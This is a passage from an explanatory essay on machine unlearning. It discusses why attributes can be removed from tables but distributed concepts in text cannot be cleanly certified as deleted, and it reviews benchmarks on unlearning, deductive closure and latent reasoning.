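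They also describe how to adjust the remaining columns so that they become independent of the attribute. For each value of the attribute, the method moves the distribution of the other columns to a common "average" distribution, changing the data as little as possible. In the tobacco example, smokers' spending centres on 0.9 and non-smokers' on −0.9, so the adjustment moves both centres to zero. The result, p − 0.9·s, shows how much a patient spends compared with others of the same smoking status.

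Xu and Strohmer state that, among all versions of the data independent of the attribute, this adjusted version is the best for predicting any outcome. That seems too strong. Suppose smokers and non-smokers have the same distribution of alcohol spending, symmetric around the average, but heavy spending goes with more disease among smokers and less among non-smokers. Alcohol spending is already independent of smoking, so the method leaves it unchanged. Reversing smokers' spending around the average would keep it independent of smoking and make it a better predictor of disease. The theorem also assumes that the remaining columns vary continuously, which excludes yes-or-no columns such as "chronic cough". Neither point affects the adjusted data's independence from the attribute.

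The adjustment uses s, so the hospital has to keep recording who smokes to keep smoking out of the predictions. The guarantee also holds only against someone who sees nothing but the adjusted figure. Anyone who also knows the patient's actual spending can subtract one from the other and work out smoking status exactly.

### What independence costs

When the outcome equals s, independence makes the model useless, because any prediction that is independent of smoking is also independent of the disease. In a less extreme case, the outcome is 0.8·s + 0.6·d, where d is workplace dust exposure, also rescaled, and is unrelated to smoking or tobacco spending.

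| Model | Variance of the outcome explained | Variance of the predictions explained by smoking |
|---|---|---|
| All columns | 100% | 64% |
| Retrained without "smoker" | 88% | 48% |
| Independent of smoking | 36% | 0% |

Deleting a column removes little of its information when the remaining columns include a close proxy for it, so accuracy falls only slightly. If the predictions must be independent of the deleted attribute, the model can no longer predict whatever part of the outcome that attribute accounted for.

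For real data, Xu and Strohmer add the mutual information to the training loss as a penalty, with a weight λ that sets the trade-off. They tested this on census incomes, reoffending, bank marketing and photographs of celebrities, with gender, race or marital status as the attribute to forget. On the first two datasets, their method had the best trade-off between accuracy and the gap in average predictions between groups. On the other two, a method that adjusts the predictions after training did slightly better. The drop in accuracy depends on how small a gap one demands.

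A gap of zero is also weaker than independence. A model could give every non-smoker a 50 per cent risk, half the smokers 10 per cent and the other half 90 per cent. Both groups would average 50 per cent, but every prediction would reveal whether the patient smokes.

For deleted records, Xu and Strohmer propose a different standard, the marginal unlearning principle. In their definition, a coin toss decides whether an example comes from the retained data or from the original mixture of retained and deleted data. A model satisfies ε-marginal unlearning if seeing its output never changes the odds of heads by more than a factor of e^ε. They prove that if a model roughly meets this standard and predicts the retained data well, its outputs must be close to those of a retrained model. The proof assumes that the retrained model has similar outputs on the two sources of data, a condition the unlearning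 method cannot control.

Like "untraining", the marginal principle removes only what the deleted records added, so it does not solve the proxy problem. The average version of the standard also needs a very small tolerance, because if the deleted records were 1 per cent of the data, someone could learn at most 0.01 bit about the coin even from the original model.

### Why the table has to state the attribute

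Checking whether a model's predictions are independent of an attribute requires both the predictions and the attribute's values. The hospital's table records whether each patient smokes, so the hospital can run the model on every row, compare the predictions for smokers and non-smokers, and estimate the mutual information between prediction and smoking status. It can do this without a retrained reference model or access to the weights. The same check can work on photographs if someone has labelled them. Each of the celebrity photographs comes with 40 yes-or-no labels, including gender and whether the person is smiling.

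If nobody recorded the attribute, estimating it from the other columns can fail. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that independence from the best guess of an attribute does not imply independence from the attribute itself.

Suppose four equally large groups of patients contain 90, 60, 40 and 10 per cent smokers. The best guess from group alone is "smoker" for everyone in the first two groups and "non-smoker" for everyone in the other two. A model that predicts disease for everyone in the first and third groups does so for half of the guessed smokers and half of the guessed non-smokers, so it passes a check against the guesses. But it predicts disease for 65 per cent of real smokers and 35 per cent of real non-smokers.

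### Removing a column from a generator

A tabular diffusion model generates new tables instead of predicting one column. It learns to turn random noise step by step into realistic rows, which a hospital might share in place of its patients' records. *On the Difficulty of Feature Unlearning in Tabular Diffusion Models*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a framework for measuring how well methods applied after training can remove a column from such a model.

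The study compares several unlearning methods, including the new Vertical Negative Preference Optimization. Negative preference optimization makes a model less likely to generate the material it should forget, and the vertical variant applies this to a column rather than to rows. Categorical columns, which hold one of a few fixed values, were consistently harder to unlearn than other columns.

One possible reason is that pushing a model away from a correct value may not remove the information. If "smoker" can only be "yes" or "no", a generator that becomes less likely to produce "yes" for a heavy tobacco spender becomes more likely to produce "no". If this reverses the answers, anyone who notices can infer the correct ones.

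Even if a method removed the column completely, someone could still recover the attribute. In the tobacco example, the average spending of smokers and non-smokers differs by about four times the spread within each group. Realistic synthetic data without a "smoker" column would still show two clusters of spending, and it would be easy to guess which one contains the smokers.

### When using a proxy is legitimate

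If the hospital promised only to remove the "smoker" column, a model that still relies on blood pressure has not failed to forget anything. Blood pressure has its own bearing on heart disease, and a model that had never seen the column would use it too. The hospital may have made this promise because it collected the smoking answers without proper consent, for example, while its right to use blood pressure was never in doubt.

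*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains that leaving out a protected attribute is often said to avoid "disparate treatment", a US legal term for intentional discrimination and for decisions based explicitly on such an attribute. But according to the paper, most researchers consider this approach insufficient, although some have defended it for particular settings.

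Making predictions independent of a column can be the wrong goal. Smokers get more lung disease, so a diagnostic model whose predictions were independent of smoking would underestimate their risk. A hospital should not want that, whether or not it removes the smoking column.

The objection fails if the hospital promised that its model would take no account of smoking, or that nobody could use it to find out who smokes. Mazhar and Galhotra give the example of a lender whose policy forbids using an applicant's precise location. If the lender deletes the location column but keeps commuting distance, which it calculates from location, an applicant who moves house still gets a different risk score. Few people would accept that the lender had stopped using location. Income may also be correlated with location, but only because the two share a cause, so under Mazhar and Galhotra's definition the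 lender may keep using income.

For a table, at least, the hospital or lender can choose which of these promises to make and test whether it kept that promise. An (ε, δ) certificate for a blanked column supports only the promise about the column itself, even when ε is zero.

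## Why a concept in text has no column to delete

### The telephone number in *Alice in Wonderland*

The tabular method works on some text. Warnecke and colleagues added the sentence "My telephone number is …! said Alice" to *Alice in Wonderland*, with an invented number of 5, 10, 15 or 20 digits in place of the ellipsis. They repeated the sentence until it affected between 200 and 2,000 training examples, then trained a network with 3.3 million weights to predict the novel one character at a time. When they gave the trained network the start of the sentence, its most likely continuation was the invented number.

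To unlearn the number, they replaced each digit in the training text with another character and applied the first-order or second-order update. As with any correction to text, this changed labels and features together. Phrases from the novel, such as "into the garden", worked best as replacements because the network had already learned those sequences of characters, so its weights had to change less.

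The researchers measured the leak by its exposure, a score that ranks the true number among all sequences of the same length by how likely the network is to generate them:

> exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the true number)

At an exposure of 10, only about one sequence in a thousand is likelier than the true number.

| Digits in the number | Original network | After more training on the corrected text | After either update |
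|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 39 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 31 | 0 |
| 15 | 109 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 99 | 57 | 0 |

Both updates reduced the exposure to below 0.001 at every length, whereas much of the exposure remained after more training on the corrected text. After the second-order update, the network completed the sentence with fragments of the novel, producing, for example, "My telephone number is mad!".

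The scores need some caution. Those for the original network are higher than the formula allows, since five digits can give at most about 17 and twenty at most about 66. The researchers may have extrapolated them from a sample of sequences. The zeros are odd too. A number that the network had never seen would have a random rank, and its exposure would average about 1.4. Taken literally, an exposure below 0.001 means that the true number is less likely than 99.9 per cent of the others, so someone who looked for the least likely five-digit numbers would have only about 70 candidates. (The researchers' own plot for a 15-digit number puts it nearer the middle, so this may be another effect of the estimate.)

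No certificate applied, because the network's loss is not convex, so the evidence for success rests on the exposure scores.

Still, the leak was gone by that measure. The method suited the task because the number was an indexed target that the researchers had planted themselves, always in the same form, and nothing else in the novel depended on it.

### From a string to a fact

Suppose the number is 58203 and an editor has also put it into the novel in other forms. Alice might say "five eight two oh three". A search for the digits misses this, but a second search for the words finds it, and a patient person could list most of the ways to write out five digits.

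The number could also be split between two sentences. Suppose Alice says that it begins with 582, and three pages later the Dormouse says that it ends in 03. Neither sentence contains the full number, and blanking either one would prevent a reader from combining the two parts, so there are at least two reasonable versions of D′.

Alice could also describe the telephone number as "one less than 58,204". Recognizing the number then requires understanding the sentence and doing the subtraction. No list of spellings will contain every such description, because there are infinitely many.

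A home address is even harder to delete. Warnecke and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a celebrity's leaked address, which people repeat in thousands of social media posts. A search finds the posts that give the address in full, but not the one about "the yellow house opposite the bakery". The address itself isn't secret, since it also appears in the advertisement that sold the house and in the neighbours' complaints about parking. The leak revealed the connection between the celebrity and the address, and deciding which text reveals that connection is partly a question about privacy. Blanking the address everywhere damages harmless text about the street, while blanking it only near the celebrity's name misses a post that gives the address and asks readers to guess who lives there.

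No standard string expresses the harm that smoking does to the lungs. A cigarette packet states it outright, but an obituary may mention forty cigarettes a day and then emphysema, an insurer may quote smokers and non-smokers different prices, and a character in a novel may stop for breath on the stairs and light another cigarette. The novel's scene barely mentions lungs, but it makes a model trained on thousands of similar scenes slightly more likely to connect smoking with lung damage. Text can therefore convey a concept to any degree, unlike a table, where each cell is either in the "smoker" column or not.

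### The missing rule

The difficulty comes down to a short argument:

1. A certificate of unlearning needs a corrected dataset, D′.
2. To produce D′, someone needs a rule that determines, for every position in the training data, whether to change it.
3. For a distributed concept, every rule that anyone has found so far misses some of the texts that carry it or deletes much else.

It follows that nobody can yet certify the absence of a concept, and of nothing but that concept, in this way.

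The first premise is part of the definition, and the second is almost as certain. The rule may be a search term, a computer program or a human editor, but it has to decide every case. Defining D′ as the text people would have written if smoking were harmless might avoid the need for a rule, but nobody can produce that text, because cigarette packets, laws, insurance prices and obituaries would all have been different too.

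The third premise is an observation about known rules, and a better rule could overturn it, but finding one is difficult when the dataset is large. Suppose a million out of a billion documents carry the concept, and a rule recognizes 99 per cent of them but wrongly selects 1 per cent of the rest. Deleting the selected documents would leave 10,000 that carry the concept, which is probably plenty for a model to learn from, and would remove about ten million that don't. A stricter rule would wrongly delete fewer documents but miss more that carry the concept.

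This argument does not rule out useful certificates for text. Any rule that someone can write down defines a D′, and a method could in principle come with a proof for that D′. A very broad rule might even remove the concept, along with much else. But the proof would cover only the rule, and someone would still have to show separately that the rule matches the concept.

### Spiderman and Mickey Mouse

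Bogen and colleagues consider a narrow and a broad rule for deleting Spiderman. Deleting every identifiable copyrighted image of him might miss photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might well prevent pictures of Spiderman, but it would remove far more than intended. Choosing a rule between these two is difficult and perhaps arbitrary, but without that choice there is no retrained model to compare an unlearning method against.

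One real example of a miss is CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model that its developers trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. Yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces a picture so close to him that Bogen and colleagues think it could count as substantially similar, the legal test for copying.

The model learned Mickey Mouse from personal photographs that people had licensed, including pictures from Disney World. The licensing rule selected images by their legal status and was not designed to remove Mickey Mouse, so the example does not show that the best possible rule would fail. It does show that a rule can miss a concept in images as ordinary as holiday photographs. A rule aimed at Mickey Mouse would have to find him in those photographs. It might also have to remove other cartoon mice, which infringe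 nobody's copyright, to prevent drawings that merely look too much like him.

The same uncertainty could affect a lawsuit. A company that retrains its model without an artist's work can hardly be sure that it has removed her influence, because other copies of the work, or works derived from it, may still be in the training data. If she accused the company of copying, it might present a similar picture from the retrained model as evidence that it hadn't copied her. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect.

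Even a request about one person does not specify exactly which data to delete. If someone asks a company to delete her photographs from its training data, the company has to decide whether this includes family pictures, or street scenes with her in the background. Face-recognition software can help with the search, but it makes mistakes and does not determine what the request covers.

Dangerous knowledge is sometimes easier to delete because it is a specific piece of data that one can look for, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But Bogen and colleagues note that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Deleting the whole curriculum would also delete the chemistry that nurses, farmers and cooks use.

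### Whether forgetting spreads to other wordings

An incomplete list of texts would matter less if a model that forgot a fact in a few wordings also forgot it in all the others. This might happen, just as a model can learn a fact from a few wordings and answer questions in others. It would not produce a certificate, but it would make the missing rule less of a problem in practice.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested this with facts about 200 famous people that language models had learned in ordinary training. Their benchmark, ORT, tests for these facts in four formats: plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, the same questions with an instruction to answer one character at a time, and the same sentences rewritten as multiple-choice questions.

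The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model assigned to the correct answer.

| Format | Original model | Rejection tuning | Gradient ascent | Concept redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 46.1 | 19.3 | 26.5 | 13.1 |
| Same, one character at a time | 42.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 | 30.3 |
| Fill in the blank | 77.5 | 51.1 | 39.5 | 31.3 |
| Same, multiple choice | 71.5 | 67.4 | 57.2 | 54.0 |

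Rejection tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the person. It lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58 per cent for plain questions, which resemble its training examples, but by less than 6 per cent for multiple choice. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting texts about the person. It lowered that probability by 42 per cent for plain questions and by less than 15 per cent when the model had to spell out the same answers.

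Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to the tokens involved. Gradient ascent on the fact that Stephen King was born in 1947 makes the token "1947" less likely after text about him. But the correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be "A", which no training example made less likely. Similarly, a year written digit by digit uses different tokens from the same year written in one piece.

Multiple choice exaggerates the difference somewhat. With four options, a model with no relevant information would still give the correct letter a probability of about 25 per cent, so a relative drop from 71.5 could not meaningfully exceed 65 per cent. The drop from rejection tuning was far below that limit.

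The method also damaged knowledge the model should have kept. On plain questions about unrelated subjects, the probability of the correct answer fell by 48 per cent, almost as much as for the people the model was supposed to forget. The model had apparently learned to refuse plain questions more than to forget particular people. The method therefore made both mistakes of a bad selection rule, even though the researchers had specified whom to forget.

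Concept redirection, Ye and colleagues' own method, changes the weights in one layer so that the model represents "Stephen King" internally as somebody else, such as Donald Trump. On this model it beat the other methods in every format, but it reduced the probability by 71 per cent for plain questions and only about 25 per cent for multiple choice. It also needs a specific string, because it works on the representation that forms at the last token of the name. It might therefore fail on a question about "the author of *The Shining*".

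Small changes in wording can matter too. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which introduces a benchmark in 174 languages, compares English paraphrases of the same question after unlearning. When the paraphrase changed a modal verb (such as "can" or "must"), models gave the correct answer a higher likelihood than they did for competing paraphrases 68 per cent of the time. For changes in word order, the figure was 42 per cent. But the figure for modal verbs was even higher before unlearning, at 78 per cent, so the ranking partly reflects which wordings already suited the models.

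Some methods still work when questions are reworded. *ICCU* (2026) describes a system of refusal rules that uses embeddings to compare each question with the forbidden subjects. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together. The system still refused the right questions when they were paraphrased or translated, whereas a competing classifier handled paraphrases but failed badly in other languages. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that also uses embeddings to recognize questions, then steers the model's activations away from the answer. On a one-billion-weight Llama model, original and paraphrased questions gave identical results, but the steering was weaker when the researchers derived it from a paraphrased version of the texts to be forgotten.

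Both methods suppress a concept while the model is answering, so they have no corrected dataset to compare with. They do suggest that software can recognize a subject in unfamiliar words. The same software could be run on the training data. Trained classifiers are the most common attempt at a rule for identifying a concept there, but they also make errors.

### When the boundary comes with the data

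Unlearning is a different problem when someone has already sorted the texts into those to forget and those to keep. *ConceptGuard*, for example, consists of 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and disinformation. In each pair, one text uses the concept harmfully and the other uses it harmlessly. The researchers train a model on all the texts and then try to unlearn the harmful ones.

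Here D′ is the harmless half, so there is no need to search for it. A model trained on that half alone is the retrained reference, at least for this last stage of training. The benchmark scores each model by its contextual separation, which is the average helpfulness of its answers to harmless questions minus the average harmfulness of its answers to harmful ones, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Llama 3.1, eight billion weights | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
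|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Best unlearning method | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The best of the four unlearning methods, which disturbs the model's activations on harmful texts and preserves them on harmless ones, achieved half the separation of the reference. Gradient ascent removed nearly as much harm as retraining, but also removed the harmless uses. On a smaller Qwen model, it lowered helpfulness to 0.08, compared with 0.33 before the model had seen any of these texts. All four methods also trained on the harmless half to protect it.

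When someone supplies the boundary, deleting one side and retraining works well, and the updates meant to imitate retraining do much worse. The reference's score is probably a little too high, because the test questions come from the same texts as the training data, and because GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model could partly tell them apart by style.

This boundary was also unusually easy to draw. The researchers took an existing collection of harmful answers and had GPT-5 assign a concept to each prompt and write a harmless counterpart. They left out concepts that are dangerous in any context. When two people checked about 1,000 of the assigned concepts, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but the texts were short and already known to be harmful. Ordinary web pages do not come in matched pairs, and one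 page can contain both harmful and harmless uses of a concept.

A good result for one concept also does not reliably predict the result for another. In *ConceptGuard*, automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

### Listing facts as triplets

Perhaps the mistake is to look for texts at all. A fact can be written in a table whatever words people use for it, with one column each for the subject, the relation and the object:

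| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | defeated | Voldemort |
| Harry Potter | studied at | Hogwarts |

In such a table a concept is again a set of rows that can be listed. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) defines a concept as all the triplets that contain the target's name as subject or object. A model has unlearned the concept if no prompt leads it to express one of these triplets, except a prompt that already states that triplet. If someone asks who defeated Voldemort and the model replies "Harry Potter", the question and answer together express the first triplet, so the model has not unlearned the concept.

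Nobody can say which training texts taught the model about Harry Potter, so the researchers use the model itself to list the facts to unlearn. They prompt it for facts about him in triplets and keep those that the original model confirms. They turn each triplet into a sentence and train the model to make the part after the name less likely. Then they prompt the partly unlearned model for triplets again, so each round can catch facts that earlier rounds missed. They also have the original model describe Harry Potter in ordinary prose, and train against those descriptions too.

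The tests of the method covered 30 real people. Some questions gave the name and asked for an attribute, such as a place of birth, and others described the person and asked for the name. The tests used only questions the original model had answered correctly, so its score started at 100 per cent. After unlearning, the model scored 0.0 per cent on both kinds of question about the target.

The researchers also compared the model's lists with triplets from Wikidata, a public database, counting only facts the original model had learned. In a second version, they supplied the types of relation to ask about, such as occupation or citizenship.

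| | Mistral, own list | Mistral, relations supplied | Llama, own list | Llama, relations supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts on the list | 38.0% | 88.0% | 42.6% | 87.1% |
| Questions about the target still correct | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attributes of other people still correct | 84.0% | 89.1% | 70.3% | 85.7% |
| Names of other people still correct | 69.8% | 74.2% | 49.3% | 66.9% |

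The evidence from ORT seems at first to contradict this. The lists left out more than half of the known facts, yet the model could no longer answer questions about any of them. Forgetting must have spread beyond the list, but it also spread to other people. With its own list, Llama lost half of its ability to name people who were not targets of the unlearning. Plain gradient ascent on Wikipedia texts was much worse, leaving about 12 per cent of those names, so the triplets do make the training more precise, and a fuller list made it more precise still. When the list is short, the method seems to remove the missing facts partly by damaging the knowledge around them. The tests also did not include multiple choice or answers spelled out by character, the formats in which forgetting was weakest in ORT.

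Nothing certifies that the list is complete. Checking each triplet with the original model removes false entries but cannot add missing ones. The 88 per cent figure is a share of the facts in a public database, and a model trained on much of the web has learned facts about people that no database records.

An experiment by Yamashita and colleagues shows that a model can stop producing valid triplets about a concept before its knowledge of the concept is gone. They trained against the triplets alone and stopped when the model could no longer produce a valid one. Mistral still answered 24 per cent of the questions about the target's attributes and named the target from a description 80 per cent of the time. For Llama, the figures were 38 and 55 per cent. The scores fell to zero only after additional training against prose descriptions.

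The researchers say that checking their definition for every possible prompt is impractical, and they treat their two kinds of question as an approximation. They also exclude knowledge of how to do something, such as make a bomb, because it does not fit into these triplets.

The harms of smoking are hard to isolate in a table of triplets too, although "smoking damages the lungs" is a valid triplet. Removing every row that contains "smoking" would also remove the row about restaurant bans, but would leave the row in which cigarettes cause emphysema, since that row doesn't contain the word. One would have to choose the rows by meaning, which requires the same kind of rule that was missing for texts.

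Even a complete and well-chosen table would list what the model has learned, but certifying its removal requires identifying what to change in the training data. Someone would still have to find every obituary, packet and novel from which the model could have learned each row.

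## How a model can rebuild a concept from the text that remains

Suppose someone finds and deletes every text that says smoking damages the lungs. Some of the remaining texts explain that cigarette smoke contains tar, and others that tar damages the lungs. A model that learns both facts may combine them. The retrained reference would then have the concept even though no text in D′ states it, and a certificate would require the unlearned model to have it about as often.

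### Deriving a deleted fact

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) represent a model's knowledge as a set of facts, together with rules for deriving new ones. The deductive closure of a set of facts contains those facts and everything the rules can derive from them in any number of steps. A model has deeply unlearned a fact if the fact is outside the closure of the facts the model retains. If the model has lost the fact but retains others that imply it, the unlearning is superficial.

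Their example is an invented family, and a small version of it needs only four facts:

| | Fact |
|---|---|
| A | Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross |
| B | Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross |
| C | Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross |
| D | Xavier Ross's wife is Camila Flores |

Two rules connect them. The first is that if a woman's husband is a child's father, the child is hers. This is wrong for stepchildren, so real families would need a more careful rule. The second is that if a man's wife is Camila, Camila's husband is that man.

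The aim is to make a model forget fact A. Deleting A alone achieves little, because facts B and C together imply it. Deleting A and C also fails, because fact D implies C, which together with B implies A again. The only sets that work without deleting more than necessary are {A, B} and {A, C, D}. Wu and colleagues call each of these a minimal deep unlearning set, meaning that A would follow again if the model kept any one of the facts in the set.

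Deleting A and B removes the identity of Wyatt's father, while deleting A, C and D removes a marriage. Nobody asked to remove either fact, and logic alone cannot determine which set to delete.

The number of choices grows with the family. Suppose the model also knows that Wyatt's sister is Zoe and that Zoe's mother is Camila. If siblings share a mother, the model can also deduce A from these two facts, so one of them must be deleted too. There are now four minimal sets. Wu and colleagues constructed a larger family, and their search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of its facts. Forgetting one fact could require deleting more than ten.

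### What it costs to block the derivations

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 fictitious people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules. They trained four language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on these facts. They then used four unlearning methods to make each model forget 55 of the family relationships, one at a time.

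The results were scored on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, measured on whichever minimal set had the largest share removed. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows.

No method reached 80 per cent on both recall and accuracy. When recall was at least 80 per cent, the best average accuracy was 77 per cent, for gradient ascent on a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights. That model therefore lost about 160 of its 700 facts in forgetting a single relationship. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved over 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships. Removing just the target, without the facts that imply it, did very little damage.

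These figures probably understate the cost of deep unlearning. A method that blocks every derivation must have removed all of some minimal set, which would give it a recall of 100 per cent. At 80 per cent, the target still follows from the facts that are left. (Two of the ten rules that the researchers print for deriving a child would also turn sons-in-law and daughters-in-law into children. This is presumably a misprint, but if the experiment used those rules, the recall scores are slightly off.)

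The researchers know every fact and rule in EDU-RELAT because they wrote them. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried deep unlearning on facts that models had already learned about the relationships between characters in the Harry Potter novels. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley.

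Since nobody has a list of the facts stored in such a model, their method, DUMIC, has to search for the supporting ones. It starts with Ron, prompts the model for related characters, and looks in the model's activations for names that its answer left out. It repeats this for each new character until some chains of facts lead to Ginny. A language model then checks whether each chain implies the target.

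DUMIC chooses which facts to unlearn by computing a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. A fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to remove facts in which the model had low confidence.

The researchers selected 100 targets with many supporting chains and compared three strategies. The table shows the results for negative preference optimization. The forgetting score for a chain is 1 if the model now gets any of the chain's facts wrong. Otherwise, it measures how far the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact has fallen. The other score is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer did not change.

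| Facts unlearned | Qwen 3.5, forgetting | Qwen 3.5, nearby answers kept | Gemma 4, forgetting | Gemma 4, nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.568 | 0.897 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.965 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Gemma's perfect forgetting score comes from a broken model, which changed its answer to every nearby question and scored zero on a separate reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left much of the support for the targets in place. On Qwen, the minimum cut produced almost as much forgetting as the most aggressive strategy and did less damage, although the model still changed its answers to 22 per cent of the nearby questions.

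The search also misses chains. For the targets on Gemma, it found 1,376 valid chains, while a separate search of a database of relationships compiled from the novels found 2,794. On Qwen, the figures were 2,618 and 3,197. Forgetting weakened as the number of targets grew, with the average score falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that missed chains are partly responsible. Even the database covers only one fictional world, and a model can also reach a fact without deducing it.

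### Facts that no document states

A model can piece together a fact from hints that reveal almost nothing on their own. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and five places identified only by a number. One training example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which puts the city somewhere on a large circle. A second distance narrows it down to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually identifies the location, in this case Paris. To make the task harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances.

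After about 5,000 training examples for each place, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 per cent of the time without writing out any reasoning. It could also use the answer to identify local foods, giving the correct one an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. It apparently inferred the cities during training, since it essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead.

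A geographer could identify City 50337 as Paris from only a handful of distances. Someone who wanted to conceal its identity would therefore have to delete nearly all of the 5,000 examples, even though none of them mentions Paris.

The hints can also be statistical. In another task, the models were trained on individual coin tosses and had to learn how biased the coin was. Telling a 70 per cent chance of heads from an 80 per cent chance with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. Yet in 30 of 32 training runs, the researchers could tell from the model's probabilities which coin it had been trained on.

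Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to rebuild dangerous knowledge in a real case, which would require much more complex inferences. They had built special datasets with little irrelevant material, and the models performed poorly on some of the harder tasks. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave to both.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a later test in which a model had to explain examples using facts from earlier training. GPT-4o first learned descriptions of fictitious chatbots, and could then infer which chatbot had produced the sample replies in its training data. This worked for only some of the chatbots' behaviours, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability.

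Information about one person can also come entirely from data about others, as in the health example from Bogen and colleagues. Suppose a company has deleted a woman's data and retrained its model, but she lives beside a former asbestos factory and most of her older neighbours, whose data remain, have lung disease. If a user gives the model her address and age, it may reply that she probably has lung disease too. Her diagnosis does not follow logically from her neighbours' health, so it lies outside the deductive closure, but the guess may well be right.

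Whether this matters depends on what she objected to. If she objected only to the company using her records without consent, Bogen and colleagues think the inference may be acceptable, as long as the company had consent for the data behind it. But they note that California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile of someone. Even a wrong guess about her health could violate her privacy.

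### Deleted text that comes back word for word

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu et al., 2025) shows that a model can sometimes reproduce an exact string, which is an indexed target, even after every copy has been removed from its training data. Models could still complete some sequences even when the filter was based on runs of only five tokens. These included a list of dates in December, the letters of the alphabet separated by hyphens, and a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office.

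A model can complete the dates or the alphabet just by continuing a pattern. Listing the presidents requires knowledge, but the model can learn their names and terms of office from many other texts and use them to reconstruct the deleted list.

In other cases, the model can probably reproduce deleted text because near-copies of it remain in the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about one billion weights. To find memorized text, the researchers gave the model the first 25 tokens of a training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. Many of the documents it completed were software licences or other boilerplate. The researchers then removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences from the training data. This can easily leave near-copies of boilerplate behind. For example, deleting a licence with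 the line "Copyright 2013" leaves the same licence from 2012.

A word-for-word completion is weak evidence that unlearning has failed, because the reference model, retrained without the removed text, might produce the same words. If it does, an unlearned model that doesn't produce them is further from the reference.

### When models fail to combine facts

The deductive closure can contain more than a model knows, because a model may hold two facts and never connect them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) give the clearest evidence of this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and an eight-billion-weight Llama 3, on facts about invented people. For example, Russ might be married to Hay in one text, and Hay might be born in a city called Showing in another. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

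The models could recall the individual facts perfectly. But when they had to combine them without writing out any steps, they did no better than chance, even though the training data included the combined question and its answer for 450 other couples. The researchers also forced the models to store the facts about marriages in earlier layers than the facts about birthplaces, so that the models could look them up in the right order, but this did not help.

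On this evidence, deleting only the direct statement of a fact might sometimes be enough. But the failure disappears under several ordinary conditions. The same models answered well when they could write out their reasoning step by step, as reasoning models now do before they answer. They also succeeded without written steps if both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or if one was a real fact from the model's original training. Two such facts can easily appear in one document, as when a web page about smoking mentions both tar and what tar does.

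Newer models also do better when they have to answer immediately. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age when he died. (He was 86, so the answer is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of such questions correctly, and 34 per cent of those that required combining three facts. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 31 and 7 per cent. But Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

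A model's failure to connect facts is also unreliable protection because, as Wu and colleagues point out, someone can extract the two supporting facts separately and draw the conclusion without the model's help. The closure is therefore the right concern for a secret, regardless of what the model can infer by itself.

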